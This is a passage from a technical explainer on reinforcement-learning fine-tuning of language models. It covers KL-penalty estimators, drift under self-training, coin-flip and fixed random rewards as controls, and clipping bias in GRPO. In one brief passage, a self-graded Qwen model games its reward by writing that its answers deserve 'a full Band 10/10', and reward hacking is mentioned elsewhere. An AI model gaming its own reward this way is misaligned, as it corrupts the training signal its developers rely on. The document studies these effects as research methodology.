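For $k_1$, the first term is the same average that came to zero for the constant reward, so putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise to the gradient but doesn't move the policy toward the reference on average. Tang and Munos (2025) demonstrated this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* with a policy that chose among 100 options. They started it away from its reference and ran KL-only updates, estimating each gradient from four samples. Correct gradients reduced the divergence, but putting $k_1$ in the loss increased it, probably because the random steps carried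 the policy further away. Tang and Munos warn that similar mistakes may affect several open-source projects, including the training libraries TRL and Open Instruct.

Putting $k_3$ in the loss, as GRPO usually does, gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Both pull the policy towards the reference, but their optimal policies differ once there is a reward. In the earlier example with a reward for correct answers, the optimal share of Python at $\beta=1$ would be 69.8% instead of 70.4%. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal share of wrong answers would be 4.6% instead of 0.004%.

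Subtracting $k_3$ from the reward is worse. Because the estimate is never negative, subtracting it also penalizes responses that have become much rarer than under the reference model, which can make them rarer still. Shah and colleagues compared the four arrangements while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems. Their results are in the last column of the table, and the other two columns follow from the formulas.

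| Estimate and position | KL-only run from the reference | KL-only run from elsewhere | Training with a real reward (Shah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Stands still | Returns | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Wanders | Wanders | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Stands still | May move further away | Collapses |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Stands still | Returns, at a different rate | Stable |

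The gradient of $k_1$ in the loss averages to zero, so training with it should resemble training with no penalty, and it did in the runs that stayed stable. But Llama became unstable at three of the four penalty strengths, and Shah and colleagues suspect that the noise added by $k_1$ was the cause. With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every strength. A KL-only run that started at its reference would not have exposed this problem with $k_3$, so the experimenter should also run the test from a model that has already moved away from the reference.

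The distance between the policy and its reference also matters. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and found that, while the policy stayed near its reference, a correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave much the same trade-off between reward and distance. They then used a 70-billion-parameter model as the reference for the 8-billion one, which amounts to a KL-only run that starts far from the reference. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, but $k_3$ barely reduced it.

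A correct gradient for each token is only part of the gradient for a whole response, because an early token affects which tokens can follow. Including this effect reduced the divergence faster in the 70-billion-parameter test. To reduce the remaining noise, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of the gradient that varies less because it uses the model's full next-token probabilities instead of only the sampled token.

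A third estimate, $k_2=\tfrac12(\ln\rho)^2$, is biased but gives the correct gradient when used in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines this gradient with the value of $k_3$. The same analysis shows that even the $k_2$ gradient is biased when an older copy of the policy produced the responses, which often happens in large training systems that sample and update at the same time.

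### Retraining on unfiltered samples

Some pipelines use the reward as a filter. They sample answers, keep the best, fine-tune the model on those, and repeat. The corresponding no-reward control trains the model on its own answers without filtering them.

If a share $p$ of a model's answers have some trait, and the model trains on $N$ of its own answers and reproduces their frequencies exactly, its new share will be $p$ on average, with variance $p(1-p)/N$. For $p=0.2$ and $N=100$, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves the corresponding result for word frequencies when simple language models repeatedly learn from text they generated. This process is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before.

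The next round starts wherever the last one ended, so the deviations accumulate. If $p_t$ is the share after $t$ rounds, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\mid p_t]=p_t(1-p_t)\left(1-\frac1N\right).$$

Applying this $t$ times, and using the fact that the average share stays at $p$, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_t)=p(1-p)\left[1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^t\right].$$

After 20 rounds with $p=0.2$ and $N=100$, the standard deviation is 17 points. A run could end at 37% or at 3%, and its graph could look like a steady trend even though no step favored either direction. Averaging ten independent runs would reduce the standard deviation to 5.4 points, while training a single run on 10,000 answers per round would reduce it to 1.8. $N$ should match the number of answers the pipeline keeps, so the control for a pipeline that samples 1,000 answers and keeps the best 100 should train on 100.

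Biologists call this process genetic drift. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), a mathematical survey, remarks that "genetic diffusion" would be a better name, since the expected frequency never changes. But eventually one in five runs would show the trait in every answer, and the other four would lose it entirely. Rare traits disappear soonest. If 1% of answers have a trait, a sample of 100 answers will lack it 37% of the time, and a model that copied that sample perfectly could never recover it.

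Adding a few fresh answers from the original base model in each round limits the drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, works out the effect of mixing data from a fixed source into such a loop and finds that the number of fresh samples matters much more than their share of the training set. In the example, adding 10 base-model answers to the 100 in each round would keep the standard deviation below 9 points however many rounds followed, whereas without them it would approach 40.

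Real networks don't copy exactly. In Gilestro's experiments, two kinds of sequence generator gave some probability to items absent from their training data, while an image generator concentrated on its most common outputs. When the image generator was trained only on its own images, its output fell from thirty distinct types to one within fifteen generations, faster than expected from chance alone. Such a bias pushes repeated runs in the same direction, whereas chance scatters them, so several runs are usually enough to distinguish the two.

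Decoding settings can introduce a bias too. Suppose the trait depends on a single token with a probability of 20%, and the experimenter samples the training data at temperature 0.7 in each round. Even with unlimited data, the share would fall to 12.1%, then 5.6%, then 1.7%. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) uses this kind of effect on purpose. It trains a model on the model's own unchecked answers, sampled at a shifted temperature and without the least likely tokens, and the model gets better at writing code. A neutral control therefore has to sample from the full distribution at temperature 1. It also has to keep every answer, because discarding those that exceed a length limit selects for shorter ones.

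### Rewards that the model supplies itself

Training without human labels or a checking program is not the same as training without a reward. In entropy minimization, the objective favours responses that the model already considers probable. A simple version uses the base model's own log-probability as the reward, $r(y)=\ln\pi_0(y)$. The ideal policy under a KL penalty is then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\ln\pi_0(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

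At $\beta=1$, this squares every probability and then rescales them to sum to 1. If a model had only two possible responses and gave the one with Python 65% of the time, that share would rise to 77.5%. The base model determines the direction of this drift, but the drift is still reward-induced because the scores contain information about the responses.

Majority voting also gives informative scores. Shao and colleagues labeled each problem with the most common of 64 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then rewarded answers that matched the label. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 27.1 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from training on the true answers.

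In Zhong's informal experiment, which also belongs with these objectives, 60 self-rewarded runs of Qwen3.5-2B ended in different personas. The model graded its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. The grading reply earned a reward only for naming a valid number, so training didn't directly favour generous grades. But an answer's content could affect its grade, and training could exploit this. One model began writing in its answers that they deserved "a full Band 10/10".

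Before training, the frozen model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, and always denied having feelings. Many trained models claimed to have feelings. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this difference, but many of the trained models would also answer yes to any question. Testing whether the self-assigned grades caused these changes would require repeating the training with grades that don't depend on the answers.

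### Why these runs cannot replace a random reward

If $r_0$ is a constant reward in the equation that splits drift into two parts, training leaves the base model unchanged, so $T(M,A,r_0)-T(M)$ is zero by construction. The comparison then attributes all the drift to the reward, including any caused by clipping or other features of the algorithm, because those features act on updates and the constant-reward run has none. When Shao and colleagues raised the probability of a reward from 0 to 0.001, still independent of the answers, accuracy eventually rose about as much as it did with a probability of 0.5.

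A KL-only run that starts at its reference has the same limitation. Starting from a drifted checkpoint produces updates, but they mostly push the model back toward the reference. Retraining on unfiltered samples also changes the model, but it has no scores from which to compute advantages, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use GRPO's clipping. Testing the effects of advantages and clipping requires scores that vary between responses but don't depend on their content.

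## Random rewards: how to build them and what the training algorithm does with them

The simplest score that varies between responses without depending on them is a coin flip. For each response, the software draws a new reward, which is 1 with probability $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise. In the 2026 conference version of their study, Shao and colleagues recommend such baselines as diagnostic controls for reinforcement learning.

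A coin-flip reward gives training nothing to aim for. Every policy earns the same expected reward, so the gradient of that expectation is zero:

$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi)&=\sum_y\pi(y)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid y]=\gamma\sum_y\pi(y)=\gamma,\\ \nabla J&=\nabla\gamma=0.\end{aligned}$$

Without a KL penalty, no policy is better than the starting point. With one, the base model is the unique best policy.

GRPO uses advantages instead of raw rewards, but the expected update is still zero as long as nothing is clipped. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and coin flips give every response the same chance of reward, so each advantage $A$ averages zero whatever the response. The expected update is therefore $\mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ln\pi(y)]=0$.

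Small programming choices can undermine a random reward. If the software seeds its random numbers with the text of the response, the same text always gets the same score, and training can favor the texts that score high. If it flips one coin per prompt, all the responses in a GRPO group get the same score, which is equivalent to a constant reward.

The experimenter can also leak information about correctness into training. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no such information if they are independent of the prompt, the response and the training history. If no other training decision uses the answer key either, swapping the key for any other leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. The proof pairs two runs that have different answer keys but the same random draws. Because training never uses the key, the runs agree at every step. An experimenter who stops training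 when test accuracy peaks is using the key, so the theorem no longer applies. It also doesn't apply when someone studying flattery keeps the most flattering checkpoint.

### Fixed random rewards

A fixed random reward assigns each possible output an arbitrary score once and then keeps it. Training can optimize this reward, so each draw of the scores pushes the model somewhere. The first push is neutral only on average over many draws:

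$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y)\Big]=\bar r\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score.

Further optimization can shift the model even on average. Suppose a model gives one answer to a prompt 80% of the time and another 20%, and two coin flips fix their scores for the whole run. In half of all draws the scores tie and nothing changes. In a quarter, only the common answer scores 1, and an ideal optimizer at $\beta=1$ raises its share to 91.6%. In the remaining quarter, only the rare answer scores 1, and the common answer's share falls to 59.5%. The average over all draws is 77.8%, slightly below the starting 80%, because the common answer has less room to rise than to fall. As the KL penalty vanishes, the average drops to 65%. If the coins were flipped again each time an answer was scored, the ideal optimizer would stay at 80% at any penalty strength.

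The scores must also depend on something that recurs across responses. A long response almost never appears twice word for word, so an arbitrary score for each complete text behaves in practice like a coin flip. Arbitrary scores for final answers are easier to learn because the same answers recur. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes a reward component of this kind in an experiment on reward hacking with a small symbol-replacement task. For each prompt, the experiment draws one of 1,023 wrong opening sequences at random and keeps it fixed.

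Coin-flip rewards show what the training procedure does when there is nothing to learn, while fixed random rewards show what happens when a model is trained toward an arbitrary target. Fixed random rewards need more repetition because the result can depend on which target was drawn. If flattery rose under most of twenty independently drawn targets, optimization pressure in general would be a plausible cause, but a rise under one target might only mean that the target happened to reward flattering answers. Drawing separate scores for each prompt averages over many targets within one run, but a single rule for all prompts, such as an arbitrary score for each possible last digit, counts as one draw however many prompts there are.

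### What group normalization does to noise

The coin's probability matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group win, the mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The advantages of winners and losers are therefore

$$A_{+}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{-}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

As *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out, these sizes depend only on the share of winners, not on what the responses contain or how confident the model is.

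With $\gamma=0.5$ and groups of 16, nearly every group contains both rewarded and unrewarded responses, and an even split gives them advantages of 1 and −1. With $\gamma=0.001$, only $1-0.999^{16}\approx1.6\%$ of groups contain a rewarded response. Such a group almost always has just one, which gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$, while the other 15 responses get −0.26 each. (PyTorch by default divides by 15 instead of 16 when it calculates the variance, which lowers the rewarded response's advantage to 3.75, the maximum that *Exploration vs Exploitation* gives.) Shao and colleagues sampled responses to 64 prompts at a time. At $\gamma=0.001$, a batch of that size contains on average one group with a rewarded response, and 36% of batches contain none.

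Normalization keeps these rare groups influential because it makes the squared advantages in any mixed group add up to 16, whether one response is rewarded or eight. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.001 therefore reduces the average sum of squared advantages by a factor of 63, but a very rare reward is still a much noisier control than no reward. The factor would be 250 if GRPO subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation.

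To match the noise in the real run, an experimenter could set $\gamma$ to the share of responses that the real reward passes. Shuffling the real rewards among the 16 responses to each prompt gives a closer match, because each group keeps its number of passing responses. Every response still has an expected advantage of zero. But this version retains some information about the prompts, because those that the model always or never solves produce no update. It therefore measures only the effect of knowing which response was better.

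Small extra rewards, such as bonuses for length or format, can determine what a random-reward run teaches the model. *EFRame* (2025) describes the problem in ordinary training, where any such bonus determines the advantages by itself when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong. With $\gamma=0.001$, the coin-flip rewards would be identical in 98.4% of groups. In those groups, a length penalty of at most 0.01 would still produce advantages of ordinary size, because the small differences in reward are divided by a similarly small standard deviation. The supposed control would then train the model to write short answers. The experimenter should remove such bonuses from the coin-flip arm, or add an arm that has only the bonuses if their effect is of interest.

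If the algorithm subtracts a constant baseline from every reward, the experimenter should also set that baseline to the coin's average. If developers keep a baseline of 0.6 because the model usually passes 60% of the time, a coin with $\gamma=0.5$ will produce advantages that average −0.1. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), the standard optimizer Adam turns such an imbalance into a change in entropy. A negative total advantage raises the probability of rare tokens, and a positive total lowers it. GRPO avoids this because its advantages sum to zero within each group.

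### Movement without a direction

A model can drift even when the expected gradient is zero, because chance movements accumulate from update to update, as they do in retraining on unfiltered samples. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) analyses this process for a bandit, a problem in which the policy repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, and receives a noisy reward. It uses the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the update for how strongly each parameter affects the policy.

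Take two equally good arms, whose rewards average 0 with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing the first arm and $\alpha$ the learning rate. To leading order, one update changes $p$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p]=\tfrac12\alpha^2\sigma^2(1-2p),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta p)=\alpha^2\sigma^2\,p(1-p).$$

The average change is a weak pull towards 50%. It is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so the zero-gradient proof, which covers only the first-order effect, does not rule it out. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.65$, a thousand updates would lower the average by about 1.4 points, but the standard deviation across runs would be about 15 points.

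The same two terms determine how entropy changes. Scatter tends to lower it, because runs move randomly towards one arm or the other, while the pull towards 50% raises it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* calculates that, for two arms, expected entropy falls if the more likely arm starts below 82.4% and rises if it starts above. In the paper's random-reward runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell with clipping on and rose with clipping off. The paper links the rise to the model's heavily skewed probabilities.

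### How clipping gives noise a direction

Training software often makes several updates from one batch of responses. Shao and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses at a time and divided them into eight updates of 128. By the later updates, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For each token, GRPO maximizes

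$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. At the first update $\rho=1$, so clipping does nothing. Later, the gradient is $A\nabla\rho$ except in two cases. It is zero if $A$ is positive and $\rho$ is already above $1+\varepsilon$, and also if $A$ is negative and $\rho$ is already below $1-\varepsilon$.

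With coin flips, positive and negative advantages have the same total weight, $\mu=\mathbb{E}[\max(A,0)]=\mathbb{E}[\max(-A,0)]$. If we treat a token's $\rho$ as independent of its own advantage, which is reasonable when training uses each response only once, the average gradient is

$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon,\\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

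Rewards and penalties cancel inside the clipping range. Above it, clipping removes the rewards, and the remaining penalties push the token's probability back down. Below it, clipping removes the penalties, and the remaining rewards push the probability back up.

These corrections favour likely tokens because the limits are proportional to the original probability. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. It can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, so it can only receive upward corrections. A token at 0.02 receives downward corrections above 0.024 and upward ones below 0.016. The upper limit is slightly closer in log-odds, at a distance of 0.19 compared with 0.23 for the lower limit. Random movements therefore hit the upper limit more often, and the corrections lower the rare token's probability on balance.

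In Shao and colleagues' coin-flip runs, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. DAPO's developers had already noticed that clipping's upper limit holds back unlikely tokens when the rewards are real, so they raised the limit in their own training method, according to a passage quoted in Interconnects.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the two clipping limits. Under random rewards, a tighter upper limit lowered entropy and a tighter lower limit raised it. With both at the usual 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell. The direction depends on the base model giving nearly all the probability to one token at most positions. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78%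 of the positions examined, so the tokens that left the clipping range were mostly unlikely ones. When training started from untrained weights, which spread probability almost evenly, entropy stayed roughly constant.

Their theory assumes that every probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a neural network, so they also tested it on Qwen2.5-3B. After one ordinary update, they copied the model and its optimizer state, then made the second update in four ways: with both clipping limits, with only the upper one, with only the lower one, and with neither. This test used real rewards. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006, and each effect changed little when the other limit was on. Because everything else was identical, this is strong evidence that clipping itself changes entropy, at least over one step.

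Such effects are small in each update and involve few tokens. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in its Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, and disputes that clipping explains the accuracy gains from coin-flip rewards.

An experimenter can switch clipping off by deleting it from the loss or by making only one update per batch, but these are different controls. Shao and colleagues got erratic results when they deleted clipping from the loss. With one update per batch, accuracy stayed within a steady range, but those runs also made an eighth as many updates. Sampling a fresh set of 128 responses before each update would avoid clipping without changing the number of updates or responses.

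### Comparing algorithms on the same noise

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test algorithms instead of models. They compared four on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with problems from the MATH dataset. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, aim to follow the true gradient or its natural version. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others in the group:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}(r_i-\bar r).$$

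REBEL takes two responses to a prompt and adjusts the policy until the difference between their log-probability changes matches the difference between their rewards, up to a constant. With coin-flip rewards, the reward difference averages zero for any pair, so the best fit is to leave the policy unchanged. The other two algorithms were GRPO and its predecessor PPO, which also clips but usually learns its baseline with a separate network.

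RLOO and REBEL left performance flat under random rewards and improved it only with real rewards. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably under random rewards. GRPO improved it on one random seed and reduced it on another.

Two seeds whose accuracy moves in opposite directions are evidence of instability, but they don't establish a bias in accuracy. Training might still bias some other trait, since a model that concentrates on its most likely answers becomes more accurate on some problems and less accurate on others. GRPO and RLOO also differ in both clipping and how they scale advantages, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either.

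Their bandit experiment gives better evidence that the drift has a direction. It had two arms with equal expected rewards and no language model. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, showed no preference, while GRPO moved towards whichever arm the base policy favoured. The clipping argument predicts this. If the base policy chooses one arm 80% of the time, the other starts at 20% and has clipping limits at 16% and 24%. The upper limit is closer in log-odds, so clipping blocks increases in the less likely arm's probability more often than decreases.

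### Biases that coin flips do not reveal

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a bias in GRPO separate from clipping. The standard loss divides each response's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, the loss pushes a 200-token answer down four times as strongly per token as an 800-token one. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer, and right answers shorter, because short right answers get the stronger push upward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives more weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions in a version called Dr. GRPO, which stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer in their training runs.

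Switching from GRPO to PPO may not remove the length bias. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source PPO implementations, even though the published PPO formula doesn't include it.

A coin-flip run can easily fail to show this bias. Short responses still get larger updates, but these raise their probability as often as they lower it, so the effects cancel on average. Shao and colleagues show mathematically that, without clipping, the expected gradient under coin flips is zero even if the loss divides by length. The bias appears only when the advantages depend on the content of the responses, as they do with a real reward.

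The experimenter should therefore run the coin flips under the same algorithm as the real reward, and then run both rewards again under an unbiased gradient. RLOO with one update per batch is a convenient choice. Apart from a constant factor, it is GRPO without clipping or either division. Suppose the four arms change the average length of answers by the following numbers of tokens, each averaged over enough runs to make chance unimportant:

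| Reward | GRPO | RLOO, one update per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | +10 | 0 |
| Real reward | +120 | +30 |

The 10 tokens in the coin-flip run are algorithm-induced drift, since they appear even when the reward carries no information and disappear when the gradient is unbiased. The other 110 tokens under GRPO are reward-induced, but the same reward adds only 30 under RLOO. The remaining 80 depend on both the reward's information and how GRPO uses it, so the developers could remove them by changing the loss but not the reward. If they had compared only the two GRPO arms, they would probably have tried to fix the reward.

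## What random rewards did to models trained on mathematics

Shao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the best-documented use of coin-flip rewards as a control. They trained the model using GRPO with no KL penalty and changed only the reward between runs. The training data was DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. Each run took about a day on eight GPUs.

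Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers by coin flip added 21.4. On this test, the information in the reward therefore accounts for 7.7 of the 29.1 points.

The result was similar for reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001. Accuracy fluctuated for a while, then rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed high. If accuracy had been equally likely to rise or fall in each run, it would have risen in all four one time in 16. With only four runs, this is modest evidence against chance.

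Other models responded differently to random rewards. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct at 36.8%. Both improved when rewarded for correct answers, but random rewards left their scores roughly unchanged or lowered them. The effect also varied among the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve only after 100 steps of random rewards, and it gained just 4.9 points on a second set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, barely improved under any reward, including the one for correct answers.

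The gain therefore depends on the base model, but base models differ in many ways at once, and researchers disagree about which difference matters.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which could raise the score by strengthening the model's habit of writing Python.

Other researchers point to contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems or their solutions during pretraining. Training on random rewards might then make it recall memorized answers more readily. A third explanation is that a model can tolerate random rewards, and may even benefit from them, if it is usually right on the training problems.

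These explanations lead to different predictions for experiments that researchers have since tried:

| Explanation | Training without clipping | Problems newer than the model | Strong models from other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens a useful habit | No reliable gain | Gain if the habit still helps | Gain only if they have such a habit |
| The model recalls test problems | Gain possible | No gain | Gain only if they have seen the test |
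| Strong models tolerate random rewards | Gain possible | Gain if the model is usually right | Gain |

### Clipping and the Python habit

It helps to work out first how much of the gain the Python habit could explain. Before training, the model used Python on 325 of the 500 test problems and got 198 of those right, or 60.9%. It got 49 of the other 175 right, or 28.0%. (Shao and colleagues also give 35.0% for answers without Python, but only the lower figure fits the overall score of 49.4%. With the lower figure, an ideal optimizer at $\beta=1$ would raise Python use by 7.0 points instead of 5.4.)

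Suppose that coin flips had changed only how often the model wrote Python, and that each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before. Raising the share of Python from 65% to its coin-flip peak of 95.6% would then have added

$$0.306\times(0.609-0.280)=10.1\text{ points},$$

which is less than half of the gain. Either Python helped unusually much on the problems where the model newly adopted it, or something else improved too. Shao and colleagues present Python as one example of a habit that training can strengthen, and they mention another candidate. Qwen2.5-Math models often get stuck repeating the same text, and answers with Python tend not to have this problem.

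To test whether clipping was responsible, the team deleted it from the loss in one experiment. In two others, they avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, either by using all 1,024 sampled responses at once or by sampling only 128. Coin-flip rewards raised accuracy consistently across random seeds with clipping, but neither accuracy nor Python use rose reliably without it. A few of the runs with clipping deleted from the loss still reached high accuracy.

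The two one-update arms made an eighth as many updates per step as the ordinary run, so they might have had too few updates to show a slow improvement. The longest runs lasted 650 steps, so they made as many updates as about 81 steps of the ordinary run. Since the ordinary run had already improved significantly by step 50, a shortage of updates probably doesn't explain why the longest runs stayed flat. The shortage is a more serious concern for the repeated runs with different seeds, which lasted about 200 steps and made as many updates as about 25 ordinary steps.

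*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports nearly the opposite result, using the same model, training problems and main settings but different training software. Across several independent runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. These frequent gains without clipping suggest that clipping isn't necessary for the improvement, as do the few successful unclipped runs in Shao and colleagues' own experiment. Clipping also didn't guarantee a gain in Oertell and colleagues' GRPO runs.

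*Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues on theoretical grounds that the bias from clipping is too weak to matter. For a single response under Shao and colleagues' settings, the average size of the unclipped training term is at least 17 times the average size of the correction that clipping makes.

This comparison does not establish that the bias is negligible over a whole run. With coin-flip rewards, the unclipped term is positive as often as negative, so its total over $N$ independent responses grows like $\sqrt N$, while a bias with a constant direction grows like $N$. If the bias were one-seventeenth the size of the noise, it would overtake the noise after about 300 responses, and each training step uses 1,024. The true bias could be much smaller, because the ratio gives only an upper limit on the correction.

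The two groups agree that clipping makes the model concentrate on its likelier outputs, but they disagree about whether this concentration caused the rise in accuracy. The main experiments in *Exploration vs Exploitation* track accuracy and entropy, not Python use, so they cast more doubt on the claim that clipping raised scores than on the claim that it increased Python use. Studies of drift in a habit, rather than in a test score, should treat these claims separately.

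### Memorized test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that popular tests were in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. In one check, they gave models the first 60% of a problem's text and had them produce the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the text of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Qwen probably could not have reproduced the missing part of so many problems unless they were in its pretraining data.

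The researchers then wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates new arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty, so no model can have seen them before. On these problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement beyond what the base model could already do. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did not.

Shao and colleagues' own results on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, show a similar contrast. On the 2024 questions, rewarding the model by coin flip added 10.2 points and rewarding correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after the model's training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 questions, so differences of less than about 2 points mean little.

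Contamination explains these results well, but other explanations partly fit too. The generated arithmetic problems are new, but they also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. Writing Python without running it may help a model organize a word problem but do little for a long calculation. If so, strengthening that habit would raise scores on MATH-500 but not on RandomCalculation, even in a model that had memorized nothing. A cleaner test would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as those in MATH-500.

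There is also evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not simply memorize final answers. Shao and colleagues report that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorized answers would not allow. But when they changed the story in the problems, the model stopped using Python. It may have learned to associate familiar wording with a method, in which case contamination and the Python habit are partly the same thing.

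Contamination alone also doesn't explain why random rewards would make a model retrieve stored answers. The model had already stored them before the reward training, and random rewards don't favour using them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random or otherwise misleading rewards switches Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Something in the training procedure would still have to cause that switch. Clipping could cause it if retrieved answers were already more likely than others, so contamination and clipping are compatible explanations.

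### Strong models and false rewards

*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers its own account, a reward-misalignment model, which considers what random rewards do to the correct answers in a GRPO group. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ answers to a problem are right. After subtracting the group's average reward $\bar r$, the total reward that goes to the right answers is

$$S=\sum_{i\ \text{right}}(r_i-\bar r).$$

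When training rewards exactly the right answers, $\bar r=n/G$ and $S=n(G-n)/G$. With coin flips, some number $g$ of the right answers get no reward, and some number $f$ of the wrong ones do. The "damage" is the amount by which $S$ falls short of its ideal value, which simplifies to

$$D=\frac{(G-n)\,g+n\,f}{G}.$$

A fair coin mislabels half of each kind on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(D)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

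In a group of 16 with 8 right answers, the average damage is 4 with a standard deviation of 1. With 14 right answers, the average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66. Damage is therefore smaller for stronger models and varies less from group to group. The paper uses this to explain why, in its experiments, models that started near 70% accuracy had smoother training curves than those that started near 50%, and why stronger models were more likely to improve.

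The formula explains the smoother curves better than the improvement. The average damage exactly equals the ideal value of $S$, so under coin flips the average push towards right answers is zero, however strong the model is. A strong model loses less only because correct rewards would have improved it less. The formula is also symmetric between right and wrong answers, so a model with 2 right answers out of 16 has the same average damage and the same spread as one with 14. Very weak models should therefore be as steady as very strong ones.

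Another theorem in the paper divides the damage according to which kind of error is more common in a group. With 12 right answers and 4 wrong ones, unrewarded right answers outnumber rewarded wrong answers in 96% of groups. The paper treats this as an advantage for strong models, since less of the damage comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers are the more common error. But under the formula for $D$, each rewarded wrong answer in this example adds 12/16 to the damage, while each unrewarded right answer adds 4/16. A group has on average two rewarded wrong answers and six unrewarded right ones, so each kind of error adds 1.5, and the two contributions are equal at every other level of accuracy too.

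The same paper also gives a reason why strong models would have a real advantage. If training concentrates a model's probability on its most likely answers, accuracy rises on problems where the most likely answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 70% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them would raise its accuracy to 84.5%, while a model that started at 30% would fall to 15.5%. This could explain gains with clipping, which lowers entropy, but not the paper's unclipped runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in which accuracy often rose while the model spread its probability more widely.

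The experiments support the model-strength explanation better than the theory does. One test used R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from its much stronger R1 model. Without clipping, coin-flip rewards raised its score on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but very large updates made its performance collapse at around step 150. With clipping, it also improved, by about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. On harder training problems from past AIME papers, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily at first, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much progress.

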